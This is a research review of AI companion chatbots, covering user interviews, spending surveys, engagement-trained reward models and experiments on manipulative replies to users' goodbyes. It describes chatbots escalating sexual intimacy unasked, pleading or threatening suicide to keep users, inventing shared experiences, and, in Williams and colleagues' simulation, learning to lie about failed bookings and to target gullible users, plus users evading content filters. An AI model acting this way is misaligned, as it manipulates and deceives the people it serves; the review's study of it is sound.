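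For their study of AI romance, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had stayed with their chatbots for months or years. Store reviews, by contrast, are usually a few sentences long and often come from people who have just given up on the app. The participants were 18 to 26 years old and came from seven countries. The researchers recruited most of them on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and interviewed each for about an hour. Thirteen participants also shared parts of their chat histories, guided by 13 prompts such as a bedtime conversation or a moment of tension, so the researchers could read some of what the chatbots had written.

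Many of the companions escalated the intimacy without being asked. For one woman, who used Claude and Gemini, the romance began when her companion ended an essay by thanking "my human partner". When she asked what it had just written, it asked whether she would be willing. One man set up a scene with ChatGPT in which he and the character slept in separate rooms, but the character climbed into his bed. A third participant's companion took her to a playground and more or less proposed.

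Others found it hard to end a conversation or a relationship. When a student told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it said it worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A Replika user who wanted to delete the app had second thoughts after the farewell conversation. In the most serious case, an abusive character on Character.AI threatened to kill itself when a woman tried to leave it.

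Two women described unwanted sexual talk. One woman's companion, on the Chinese app Maoxiang, turned every topic toward sex. When she objected, it told her that their relationship "had already reached that stage". The other woman was role-playing a dinner when the character said it could not control itself. It apologized when she told it to stop, then started again.

Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interest rather than their own. The definition covers a chatbot that begs a user to stay, one that charges for a kiss, and older designs such as a pop-up that makes people feel guilty for declining an offer.

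The concept is useful because it identifies how the chatbot exploits people's feeling that they should comfort someone who is hurt and make up after a quarrel. A product can turn both habits into more messages. But the definition also requires that the product benefit, and the interviews rarely show that it did. Several of the clearest cases of escalation involved ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose makers do not sell romance as a paid extra, though they may still benefit if an attached user keeps a subscription. The model may also have simply been continuing a romantic story the way such stories usually go.

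Some of the escalation came from the users. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which covers the same 16 people, describes a woman who declared her love to DeepSeek. It replied that she should love someone in the real world. She insisted for three or four days and told the chatbot that it was hurting her, and it finally agreed to be her partner. Claude began to refuse the first woman's requests for intimate conversation after a safety update, and they argued about it. These two cases count against Chen and Hiniker's general conclusion that AI companions are designed to hold on tightly to their users.

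### How little the interviews contain about money

Chen and Hiniker's results include specific remarks about paying from only two of the 16 people. One is the woman whose arguments with her companion used up her free messages. The other is a 20-year-old man who used Kindroid and Xoul and thought "the $40 is worth it".

One autistic Kindroid user was paying for understanding. When he complained about his family, the character replied that its own family had also seemed to hate its autism. The character has no family, so the shared experience was false, but he said it helped his mental health. During a meltdown, his relatives would send him to his room to use Kindroid, and he came back calm after about 20 minutes.

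In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, the same man also said that he preferred a relationship in which he could talk openly about sex. Many of his friends are artists who strongly oppose AI, so he lied to them about using it. He had tried to leave the app, but became lonely and went back. "I just cannot stop using it," he said. He is satisfied with the app but also feels unable to quit, so a survey that measured only satisfaction or only dependence would miss part of his experience.

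Seven of the 16 participants had broken up with a companion, and five of those seven later returned. This fits the argument that attachment makes users slow to leave, but the group is tiny and its members were attached enough to volunteer for the study. Some of them may not have paid for the chatbots they used.

None of the participants described a sexual advance that ended in a request for payment. Chen and Hiniker's published sample questions are about arguments, closeness and messages to the company. People who weren't asked about spending may not have thought to mention it, so the lack of such stories is only weak evidence that these advances didn't happen. The interviews support a claim about escalation and emotional pressure, but provide almost no evidence about sales of sexual content.

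### Surveys of spending, pressure and regret

The closest thing to a survey of spending comes from China. In *Loneliness to consumption intention* (2026), Yao, Tian and Kim asked 393 adults who used companion apps at least twice a week how willing they were to pay for things that enrich the relationship, such as outfits, exclusive voices and gifts for the character.

Lonelier users felt a stronger emotional bond with their companion, and those with a stronger bond were more willing to pay. Users with a stronger wish to escape everyday life were also more willing to pay, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the bond.

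These results fit the argument that companies profit from attachment, and they add some of the numbers it has lacked. They do not show that attachment causes spending. All the answers come from a single point in time, and a user who pays for a better voice may become more attached because of the voice. Yao and colleagues also stress that they measured intentions, not actual spending. Their account of paid features does not single out sexual content, so the study is about closeness in general.

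American surveys focus more on use than on spending. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) found that 27% of about 4,000 US adult internet users had turned to AI for emotional or social purposes, then questioned 1,000 such people in detail. The first 71 questions cover friendship, trust, loneliness and feelings of loss if the AI disappeared. One is about pressure to respond in certain ways, but none is about spending or pressure to pay.

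*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found worries about emotional manipulation by companies in 2.3% of posts. One user said the model had suddenly begun to push for flirting and touching. The user did not mention a price. The percentage is only a rough measure of how often users bring up manipulation, and it has the same weakness as the one from the Replika reviews: people post about whatever is on their minds that day, and members of this community tend to like their companions.

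Users who express regret mostly mention time and self-respect. An 18-year-old in Chen and Hiniker's group used a service called Leakshaven for sexual conversation during his exams and stopped when they were over. "Part of me wishes that it had never happened at all," he said, because other students got through their exams without an AI partner. He did not complain about the cost, but at least one Replika reviewer demanded a refund, accusing the company of using sex to sell the app and then denying it.

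No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked users how much they spent on erotic features, whether a chatbot's sexual advance led them to pay, or whether they later regretted the purchase.

### Users who want erotic content

Many people want romantic or sexual conversation with a chatbot, and some go to considerable trouble to get it. The Insider, a news site, reports on a national US survey in which nearly 19% of respondents had chatted with an AI that imitates a romantic partner. Among those aged 18 to 29, the figure was more than 25%. Of these young users, 7% said they had masturbated during a conversation, though people may be reluctant to admit this.

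*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,078 posts from Reddit communities for Character.AI users and found that complaints about too little sexual content far outnumbered complaints about too much. Character.AI had added filters over the years, and users were annoyed when a reply stopped halfway through or a character refused to kiss or cuddle. They traded advice on getting around the filters and congratulated those who managed it.

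The two studies looked for different things, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the Replika reviews. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for complaints of harassment, so their 800 cases could not include Replika users who wanted more erotic content. Kieserman and colleagues read posts by people who liked Character.AI enough to discuss it online while the company was restricting sexual content. Neither study can show what most users of companion chatbots want.

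The characters people create for the platform are further evidence of demand. Kieserman and colleagues examined the descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular characters and found that 63% set up an intimate relationship with the user, as did 51% of a random sample of 1,000 characters. Their definition of intimacy is broad enough to include a secret crush, and the descriptions record only what the creators hoped for, not how the chatbots behaved. But these characters were made by other users, not by the company to sell subscriptions, and people chose to talk to them.

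Some of this demand probably came from minors before Character.AI restricted teenagers' access. One in five of the popular characters had a school setting, and many Reddit users who worried about their heavy use mentioned classes and homework. The argument that adults are entitled to erotic content does not apply to minors.

Users describe several benefits. Some people on Reddit said a chatbot let them feel loved or cared for, which they had never felt with a partner. Others explored sexual interests they would have been ashamed to reveal to another person. Most participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* thought their relationship had been good for them, and several said it had taught them to express their feelings. In *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), one person told Axios, "We're lonely, not stupid," objecting to the idea that users do not understand what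 they are buying.

These reports are sincere, but they come from people who chose to speak, and nobody compared them with similar people who did not use a companion. They mostly concern companionship and romance, so they provide little evidence about erotic content. As late as January 2025, *Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences* noted that no reliable source described how or why people exchange sexual messages with AI, or whether it helps or harms them. The article quotes one user who came for a sexual role-play, took things slowly and ended up with a touching platonic story.

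For some people, the same privacy and freedom lead to compulsive use. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots, 23 of which involved sexual use. One person, frustrated with Character.AI's filter, moved to the less restricted Spicy Chat and soon could not stop, but also remembered feeling included. Another deleted an app in disgust after a sexual role-play in a doctor's waiting room. Because the study looked only for people with a problem, it does not measure how often erotic use becomes compulsive.

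Users who want erotic content also don't necessarily welcome every advance. A Character.AI user complained that a character proposed marriage after a single compliment, saying it should fall in love, "but not right away". The Replika reviewer who paid for a romantic partner objected to being assaulted. Both users would count as satisfied in a sales report that recorded only what they chose or bought.

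Restrictions have drawbacks for users too. *Technically Love* (2026) sorts about 3,300 Reddit posts on companion AI by topic. About 26% concern the platforms' rules and decisions, including censorship and limits on sexual role-play, while 6% describe an intimate relationship with a chatbot. The posts about platforms suggest that these users often saw the company as interfering in their relationship with the chatbot. Their share does not measure demand for sexual content, because they also cover model changes and banned accounts.

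Some people on the Character.AI forums believe that the characters make advances because they pick up sexual habits from other users' conversations. A Replika reviewer similarly reasoned that if the app learns from its dialogues, people must have turned it into "a big pervert".

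## How engagement becomes a training target

The forum users who believed that characters pick up habits from other people's conversations were guessing at a real practice. A company can record how people react to a chatbot's replies, train a second model to predict those reactions, and use the predictions to decide what the chatbot writes. If flirtatious replies keep people writing, the predictions will favour them, even if nobody instructs the chatbot to flirt.

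*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), from the company behind the app CHAI, is the clearest public account of how engagement becomes a training target. It describes a system built on GPT-J, an open language model that is tiny by today's standards. The system is now dated, but the team was unusually open about it and released its models and the anonymized conversations used in training.

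### From users' behaviour to a score

The developers first fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature, because fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then needed replies labeled as engaging or unengaging. Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive, so they took the labels from what users already did.

| What the user does | When a reply counts as engaging |
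|---|---|
| Keeps writing | The user sends at least K more messages after it |
| Can press a button for a different answer | The user does not press it |
| Can give one to four stars when asked | The reply gets at least a set number of stars |

A reward model, much smaller than the chatbot, learned to predict these labels. For any possible reply r, it estimates the probability that the reply will turn out to be engaging:

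**R(r) = P(engaging | conversation so far and r)**

When a user writes something, the chatbot drafts N different replies, the reward model scores them all, and the app sends the winner:

**reply sent = the draft with the highest R(r) among r₁, r₂, …, r_N**

Engineers call this best-of-N selection, and the team normally used four drafts. It changes which draft is chosen without changing the chatbot itself.

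Take an invented conversation with five replies, and set K to 1, so that a reply counts as engaging if the user answers it at all. (The formula in the paper gives one reply both labels by mistake, but the wording is clear.)

| Reply | What the chatbot writes | Does the user answer? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about the user's day | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | Asks what the boss said | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | Jokes about the boss | Yes | 1 |
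| 4 | Tells the user it missed them | Yes | 1 |
| 5 | Suggests sleep before an early shift | No | 0 |

The user took the advice and went to bed, so the most helpful reply gets the only bad label. With K set to 2, the fourth reply would also get a 0, because the user sent only one more message after it. A single conversation has very little effect on the reward model, but the team had 50 million partial conversations. If people often leave after a chatbot suggests sleep, the reward model can learn to give that suggestion a low score.

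The next evening, the user writes that they feel lonely. The chatbot drafts four replies, and the reward model gives them these invented scores:

| Draft | R(r) |
|---|---|
| Asks what happened | 0.81 |
| Suggests calling a sister | 0.64 |
| Suggests an early night | 0.52 |
| Wishes it were lying next to the user, and offers to describe what it would do | 0.88 |

An app that generates several drafts of each reply and sends the highest-scoring one can make a rare behaviour common. Suppose that one draft in ten is flirtatious and that flirtatious drafts always score highest. With four drafts per reply, the chance that at least one is flirtatious is 1 − 0.9⁴, so about 34% of the replies the user sees are flirtatious. With 16 drafts, about 81% would be.

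It is unclear whether real reward models score flirtation this highly, but *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) hints that they might. In chat logs from heavy chatbot users, a message of romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. But the analysis counted romantic messages from users as well as from chatbots, and people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more inclined to flirt. A better test, which nobody seems to have published, would give the released reward models pairs of replies that differ only in whether they flirt.

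### What the tests on CHAI's users found

In A/B tests, the team randomly gave users the chatbot with or without a reward model. According to the paper's summary, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%, though the largest gain in length among the individual tests in the main text is 54%. These increases are relative, so if 10 of every 100 new users would normally be active on day 30, a 30% increase would make it 13.

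The summary presents the longer conversations as the cause of the better retention, but the thirty-day test, which compared three reward models, doesn't fit that explanation well.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
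| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, possibly because people also write back when they dislike something. If a user answers an advance with "stop", the conversation continues, so the advance counts as a success when K is set to 1. If the user asks for a different answer instead, the advance counts as a failure under the second label. A chatbot selected only for longer conversations could therefore keep making advances after a user refuses, which many Replika users complained that theirs did.

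Star ratings were less useful, because 84% of the rated replies had the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. One that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%, so avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding excellent ones.

Computing costs limited how many drafts the team could generate for each reply. Using eight drafts instead of four made conversations another 6.9% longer but doubled the cost of generating replies. Waiting also put users off. When the team deliberately added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter.

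Irvine and colleagues did not measure sexual content or purchases, so their results cannot show that the selected replies were more flirtatious or that the app earned more from them. The paper also went online with some numbers missing, including the gain from setting K to 2, which appears as "X%", so it is better evidence of how the method works than of how large its effects are.

The 2023 system can't by itself explain the explicit messages that the CHAI app produced in the 2025 walkthrough, because the company had changed its models and training methods several times by then. According to the timeline on its website, Chai Research added best-of-four selection to the app in March 2023, moved to a model with 13 billion parameters in April, and later trained with PPO, DPO and GRPO. These training methods change the chatbot itself so that it tends to write a high-scoring reply on the first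 attempt.

The company also tried combining models. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a blend of three moderately sized models could match or beat a far larger one in a thirty-day test on the app's users. Blending makes it harder to trace a character's advance on a user to the training of any one model.

### When a few users reward harmful replies

Training on users' reactions can also teach a chatbot to treat some people differently from others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker had trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and reacted to the chatbot's replies with approval or disapproval. The researchers retrained the chatbot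 on these reactions, collected new ones and repeated the process.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved when it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging users to go ahead. In another, the chatbot tried to book a flight, but the tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had worked.

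Not everyone would approve of a therapist who recommends drugs, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2% of users did. The background descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. After training, the chatbot encouraged the 2% to take drugs and gave everyone else sensible advice, since that combination earns the most approval. The chatbot still did this when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible, so it could use other cues to identify these users.

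The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding examples of safe behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. It improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), which could give a developer false confidence. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped more in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about the error and began talking users out of the trip instead.

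A companion chatbot trained in this way might flirt mainly with people whose messages sound lonely. An auditor with a cheerful test account would then see little of it, and the company's averages might look fine too. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments involved no romance, payments or real people. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. It seems safe to assume that companion apps have such users, but that doesn't show that any app has learned to single them out.

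### Later results with real users

Since 2025, companies have published several accounts of training on real users' reactions, and the problems they describe are milder. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's general assistant to earn heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users give to only about one message in a thousand. The team chose these reactions partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later.

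In a live test, the version with the strongest emphasis on hearts received 28% more of them than the version without that emphasis. Its tone became bubblier, and it could overuse closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often give a heart as they leave. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since users seldom reward a chatbot for refusing. The team used a separate safety score to counter this, but safety still declined somewhat. In a companion app, the same bias would penalize a character for turning down a sexual request or telling a user to slow down.

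Meta's work on characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger is closer to companion chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight successive versions with their predecessors in week-long tests, and seven of the eight versions increased engagement. The largest gain was a 19.4% increase in how much people used the characters, among those who used them at all.

Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared two replies and chose the more engaging one. They had also built models that predicted users' behaviour, such as whether someone would write again within ten minutes, but decided these were too easy to game for direct training. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The share of positive reactions also differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images.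 A reward model could therefore score well by identifying the kind of conversation rather than the quality of the reply.

Optimizing too hard for a reward model's scores can also reduce engagement. One version of Meta's model beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons, yet use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. A company that trained a character to flirt at every opportunity might likewise see high reward model scores while users gradually leave.

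Nie and colleagues also let the chatbot send unrequested pictures whenever it judged that one would enrich the conversation. This was the main reason for a further 2.1% increase in how regularly people used the characters. They don't describe the pictures as sexual or for sale. Unrequested pictures can therefore raise engagement by themselves, so sending one is not enough to show that a company is trying to sell something.

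The most recent account concerns Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour, including whether the user would return within a few days. In simulated conversations, choosing replies by predicted return visits alone did little for retention, because a single reply has almost no visible effect on whether someone comes back next week. Choosing them by a balanced mixture of 26 signals worked more than twice as well.

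Some narrower targets came close to the mixture in predicted retention but had side effects. Choosing replies that users would agree with achieved 95% of the mixture's gain, but users wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress only because they were disclosing less. Choosing replies that drew long messages led users to dwell on their problems. A setting that favoured short messages from users had the highest predicted retention, but the team chose the balanced mixture instead. The version it released still improved retention in a live test.

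Zhu and colleagues argue that a mental-health chatbot can help only people who come back. Their practical reason for using return visits is that the app logs them automatically, whereas many users never fill in a symptom questionnaire. A companion company faces the same temptation to train on what it can easily count, and could have chosen the setting that this team did not.

None of these three teams reports checking whether the chatbot treated a small group of users worse than the rest. They mostly compared averages, which would barely change if 2% of users had a bad experience. Their results therefore neither confirm nor rule out the targeting that Williams and colleagues found in simulation.

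### Four explanations of an unrequested advance

Training on users' reactions is one of at least four ways a companion chatbot could come to make unsolicited advances. The others are the fiction and role-play in its training text, its character description, and a scripted sales trigger.

The simplest explanation for chatbots turning romantic is that they learned from fiction. In many stories, two people who confide in each other late at night fall in love, and a language model may continue a chat the same way. CHAI deliberately gave GPT-J this tendency by training it on novels before any user had rated a reply.

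Earlier messages in a conversation can strengthen such a tendency during training. In an experiment at Meta, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from their reward model's input so that it could not favour them. The average number of emojis per chatbot reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied and amplified the style of earlier messages. It might also copy and amplify a joking compliment.

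If chatbots learn to make advances from users' ratings, some users receive advances because other users liked them. Suppose 60% of ratings for flirtatious replies are positive, compared with 50% for other replies. A single model trained on all the ratings will flirt more with everyone, including the people who gave the other 40% of ratings. One person's downvotes would have little effect, which would fit the complaints that downvoting Replika's advances did not stop them.

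The character's description matters more as models get better at following it. Between the second and eighth versions of Meta's character model, the share of replies that violated the instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. With a model like that, one line calling a character seductive can set the tone of every conversation. But one Replika flirted with a user who had set it to be a brother, which is hard to explain by its description.

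When a chatbot's advance comes with a blurred picture and a price, a scripted trigger is the best explanation, because a language model alone produces neither. A script should also leave a recognizable pattern, such as many free users getting the same message at the same point in the conversation.

Replika's history fits a mixture of these explanations. The chatbot used the language model GPT-2 from March 2020 and the much larger GPT-3 from June 2020, then dropped GPT-3 around January 2021. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote on Reddit that by August 2021 Replika was using an in-house version of GPT-2 that the company had tuned on user feedback. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that the move to this less constrained model may have contributed to the rise in complaints of sexual harassment.

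The timing only partly supports this. Complaints had already increased while Replika was using GPT-2 and GPT-3, before the version Kuyda described, so the training text may have been enough to start the problem. The largest surge came with the selfie feature, a year after her post. The in-house model was also far smaller than GPT-3 and may have been worse at staying in a role such as "brother". Namvarpour and colleagues do not report what kind of feedback the company used. It could have been upvotes, longer conversations or something else, and each would have trained the chatbot to behave differently.

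Tests that change one thing at a time could separate the four explanations.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction in the training text | Compare the model before and after its training on fiction, with the same neutral character | More advances afterwards |
| Users' ratings | Switch off the reward model, or use a version trained without ratings, for randomly chosen users | Fewer advances |
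| Character description | Keep the model and exchange the description | The advances follow the description |
| Scripted sales trigger | Open many free and paid accounts and send each one different messages | The same advance at the same point, mainly to free users |

Outsiders could run the last test today. The others usually require access to the company's models, though anyone can run them on models that are free to download. Testing would have been especially easy for the company behind CHAI in 2023. Its A/B tests already included users whose chatbot ran without a reward model, so it only needed to count the sexual messages in each group.

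*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to conversations between companion chatbots and vulnerable users, estimating which goals would best explain the chatbots' replies. This method could show that an app behaves as if it were pursuing closeness with lonely users, but not why, because training on fiction, a flirtatious character description, and training on users' ratings might all produce the same conversations.

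### Purchases as a training signal

No company appears to have disclosed using purchases as labels to train a chatbot. Nie and colleagues tried five user signals: continued conversation, love reactions, thumbs up, thumbs down and written feedback. Han and colleagues mention a few others that a company could use, such as whether someone returns the next day, but they don't mention purchases.

The nearest thing to a disclosure again concerns CHAI. On its timeline, Chai Research says its November 2025 research on training with human feedback had "the goal of increasing user revenue and screentime", and it reports a 25% increase in revenue and screen time for December. On its *Applied Research* page, the company also credits better AI with raising "metrics such as monetization and engagement". At least one companion company therefore trains its chatbot with revenue as an explicit goal, though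 it does not mention sexual content as a means to it.

The company could pursue such a goal in two ways. It could label replies by whether the user bought something soon afterwards and train a reward model on those labels. Or it could train several versions of the chatbot on ordinary engagement, give each to a random group of users, and keep the version that earns the most. The second method still selects for behaviour that sells, even though it uses no purchase labels. The timeline's wording is compatible with both.

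Purchase labels would be hard to use because purchases are rare. If 100 new users each receive 50 replies and two of them subscribe, only two of the 5,000 replies (0.04%) come directly before a purchase. That is less than half the rate of heart reactions at Meta, where the training set contained about 100,000 hearts. To collect 100,000 first subscriptions at a conversion rate of 2%, a company would need five million sign-ups. In-app currency would supply labels faster, since the same person can buy it many times. A company could also use a more common step that comes before a purchase, such as a tap on a locked picture.

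Whether a chatbot learns to use teasers depends heavily on the label used in training. Suppose a character makes an advance, a subscription screen interrupts the scene, and of 100 users two pay and 98 close the app. If the label is whether the conversation continues, the advance gets 98 bad labels and two good ones, so the chatbot learns to avoid it. If the label is a purchase, the chatbot learns to repeat the advance, because it scores better than a kind reply that never leads to a sale. The difference shrinks if most people dismiss the screen and keep chatting. Still, training for longer conversations should mostly produce flirtation that continues for free. An advance that stops at a paywall is more likely to come from a script, or from a company that trains or selects its chatbot for sales.

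## Experiments on emotional pressure and relationship-seeking chatbots

Randomised experiments show that a clingy or teasing reply can keep people in a conversation after they have said goodbye, and that a month with a friend-like chatbot leaves people slightly sadder to stop using it. None of these experiments involved selling anything, so they provide evidence about engagement and attachment but only indirect evidence about paid intimacy.

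The most detailed work concerns goodbyes. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that between 11% and 20% of companion users, depending on the data set, said goodbye to the chatbot before leaving. On some apps, more than half did so after long conversations. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School told the Gazette that a goodbye signals to the app that the user is about to leave, and that a company that earns money from engagement will be tempted to act on that signal.

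### How six apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues held 200 short conversations on each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two people sorted the 1,200 replies and agreed on nearly all of them. The paper calls these "real farewells", but the researchers wrote the goodbyes themselves.

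The chatbots' replies used six manipulative tactics. A character might complain that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something the user would miss, plead that it needed the user, demand an answer, hold the user back by force in the role-play, or carry on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. In the five apps other than Flourish, 374 of 1,000 replies used at least one of these tactics, which is the source of the often-quoted 37%. With Flourish included, the share is 31%.

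In one hint that is close to a teaser, the character says as the user leaves that it took a selfie today and asks whether the user wants to see it. Hints of all kinds, including some that didn't offer a picture, appeared in 58 of the 1,000 replies. The test stopped at the character's reply, so it could not show whether the selfie was free, blurred or locked behind a payment.

An app can also exploit the end of a chat through its interface. Rauh and colleagues observed that HiWaifu shows a pop-up suggesting similar characters every time the user closes a chat.

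Flourish, a wellness app from a public-benefit company (a business with a legal commitment to a social purpose as well as profit), was the comparison case. None of its 200 replies was manipulative, so its true rate of manipulation in such short chats is very probably below 1.5%. This shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave without manipulating them. The result is much weaker evidence about incentives, because all 200 replies came from one company. Flourish also differs from the other apps in its purpose and characters, and probably in its model and instructions, and any of these differences could explain the result.

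The other five apps differ greatly, even though all of them sell premium extras. PolyBuzz used a manipulative tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Chai's low rate is hard to explain by incentives alone, because its maker has selected replies for engagement since 2023. But the researchers reached Chai through a programming interface, and its replies there may differ from those in the app. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, so some of the clinginess may come from the character descriptions.

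### What happened when people tried to leave

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments to test whether such replies work. The samples add up to 3,458 US adults, although the total in the paper's summary is 3,300.

In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They then had to send one of three farewell messages. Each person received one of six replies at random, either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. They could then keep chatting for up to ten minutes or end the conversation with a prominent button, which opened a pop-up asking whether they were sure. The researchers paid participants for the extra time but did not tell them beforehand, so nobody stayed for the money.

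All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent 3.60 further messages on average, against 0.23 after a neutral goodbye. The difference of 3.37 messages is more than 14 times 0.23, hence the "14x" increase in the paper's headline. The reply also kept people about 82 seconds longer than the neutral goodbye. The other four replies produced between four and seven times as many messages as the neutral goodbye.

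Part of the effect comes from the wording. The character says it has one more thing to say and then stops, so anyone who wants to hear it has to write back. A blurred picture works similarly, except the user has to pay instead of replying.

The researchers also asked people how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why the hint kept them talking. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, probably because angry people wrote something short and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. These findings are less secure than the rest of the analysis because people's feelings, unlike the replies they got, were not randomly assigned, and people described them only after the conversation had ended.

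De Freitas and colleagues then read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One participant reassured a pleading character that it had been "more than enough". Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Both replies would count as engagement at a company that counts messages, and under CHAI's reward model.

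The second experiment tested whether the hint works better once people know the character. In it, 1,160 people chatted with Jessie for either five or 15 minutes, then received the hint or a neutral goodbye. The hint again kept people longer, and the length of the earlier conversation made no detectable difference. People who saw the hint were more curious than the others but did not expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more.

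This tactic can therefore work on users who aren't attached to the chatbot, which fits the reports of teasers within minutes of installation. But ten extra minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is a weak test of attachment. Guilt might matter far more to someone who has used a companion for months, like several of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed.

### What the tactics might cost the company

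In the last experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app from a fictional company called Companiona. They read a short exchange in which a user said goodbye and the chatbot gave one of the same five manipulative replies or a neutral one. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, and whether the company should be liable for harm. The table shows these ratings alongside the earlier results.

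| Reply to the goodbye | Replies in the audit, out of 1,000 | Messages sent afterwards | Would stop using the app | Would speak badly of it | Company is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 46 | 35 | 58 |
| Hints at one more thing | 58 | 3.60 | 43 | 36 | 64 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 50 | 1.59 | 74 | 67 | 76 |
| Demands an answer | 74 | 1.46 | 60 | 52 | 61 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 128 | 0.98 | 48 | 39 | 66 |
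| Pleads that it needs the user | 79 | 0.93 | 70 | 62 | 76 |

Force and pleading hurt the company on every measure, while complaining that it was too soon to leave raised only the rating for liability. The hint, which held people longest, did the company no detectable harm, since its small differences from the neutral reply could be due to chance. People did, however, rate it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

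These ratings reflect people's intentions about an imaginary app after reading a single message. Even the neutral reply scored 46 for intention to stop, so the ratings cannot be used to predict how many subscribers would leave. The experiments also did not measure effects on conversion and churn, which determine whether a tactic is profitable.

The table is also some evidence against the idea that companies had carefully tuned these replies. An app tuned to keep people talking should mostly use the hint, yet complaints that the user was leaving too soon were more than twice as common. Pleading also appeared more often than the hint, even though it gained the fewest messages and caused nearly the most resentment. This looks more like a language model producing melodrama by default than a company choosing the most effective reply. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes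 from training, developers' instructions or something else.

The experiments cannot show whether a locked selfie would sell well, because everything in them was free. A locked selfie relies on the same curiosity as the hint, but its price also makes the motive obvious. In an April 2026 summary of the work, De Freitas adds that people who perceive an intention to manipulate them are less likely to continue out of curiosity. A price might therefore destroy the effect that the teaser depends on.

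### A month with a friend-like chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) changed a chatbot's whole manner and followed people for four weeks. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations. Adding the vector made the model behave more like a friend with feelings of its own, and subtracting it made the model more like an impersonal tool. The researchers used five strength settings, from −1 to +1.

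They steered the model instead of giving it written instructions partly because users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions, which would have undermined the random assignment. In tests with simulated requests such as "act more like a tool", the steered model barely changed, while models with written instructions changed a lot.

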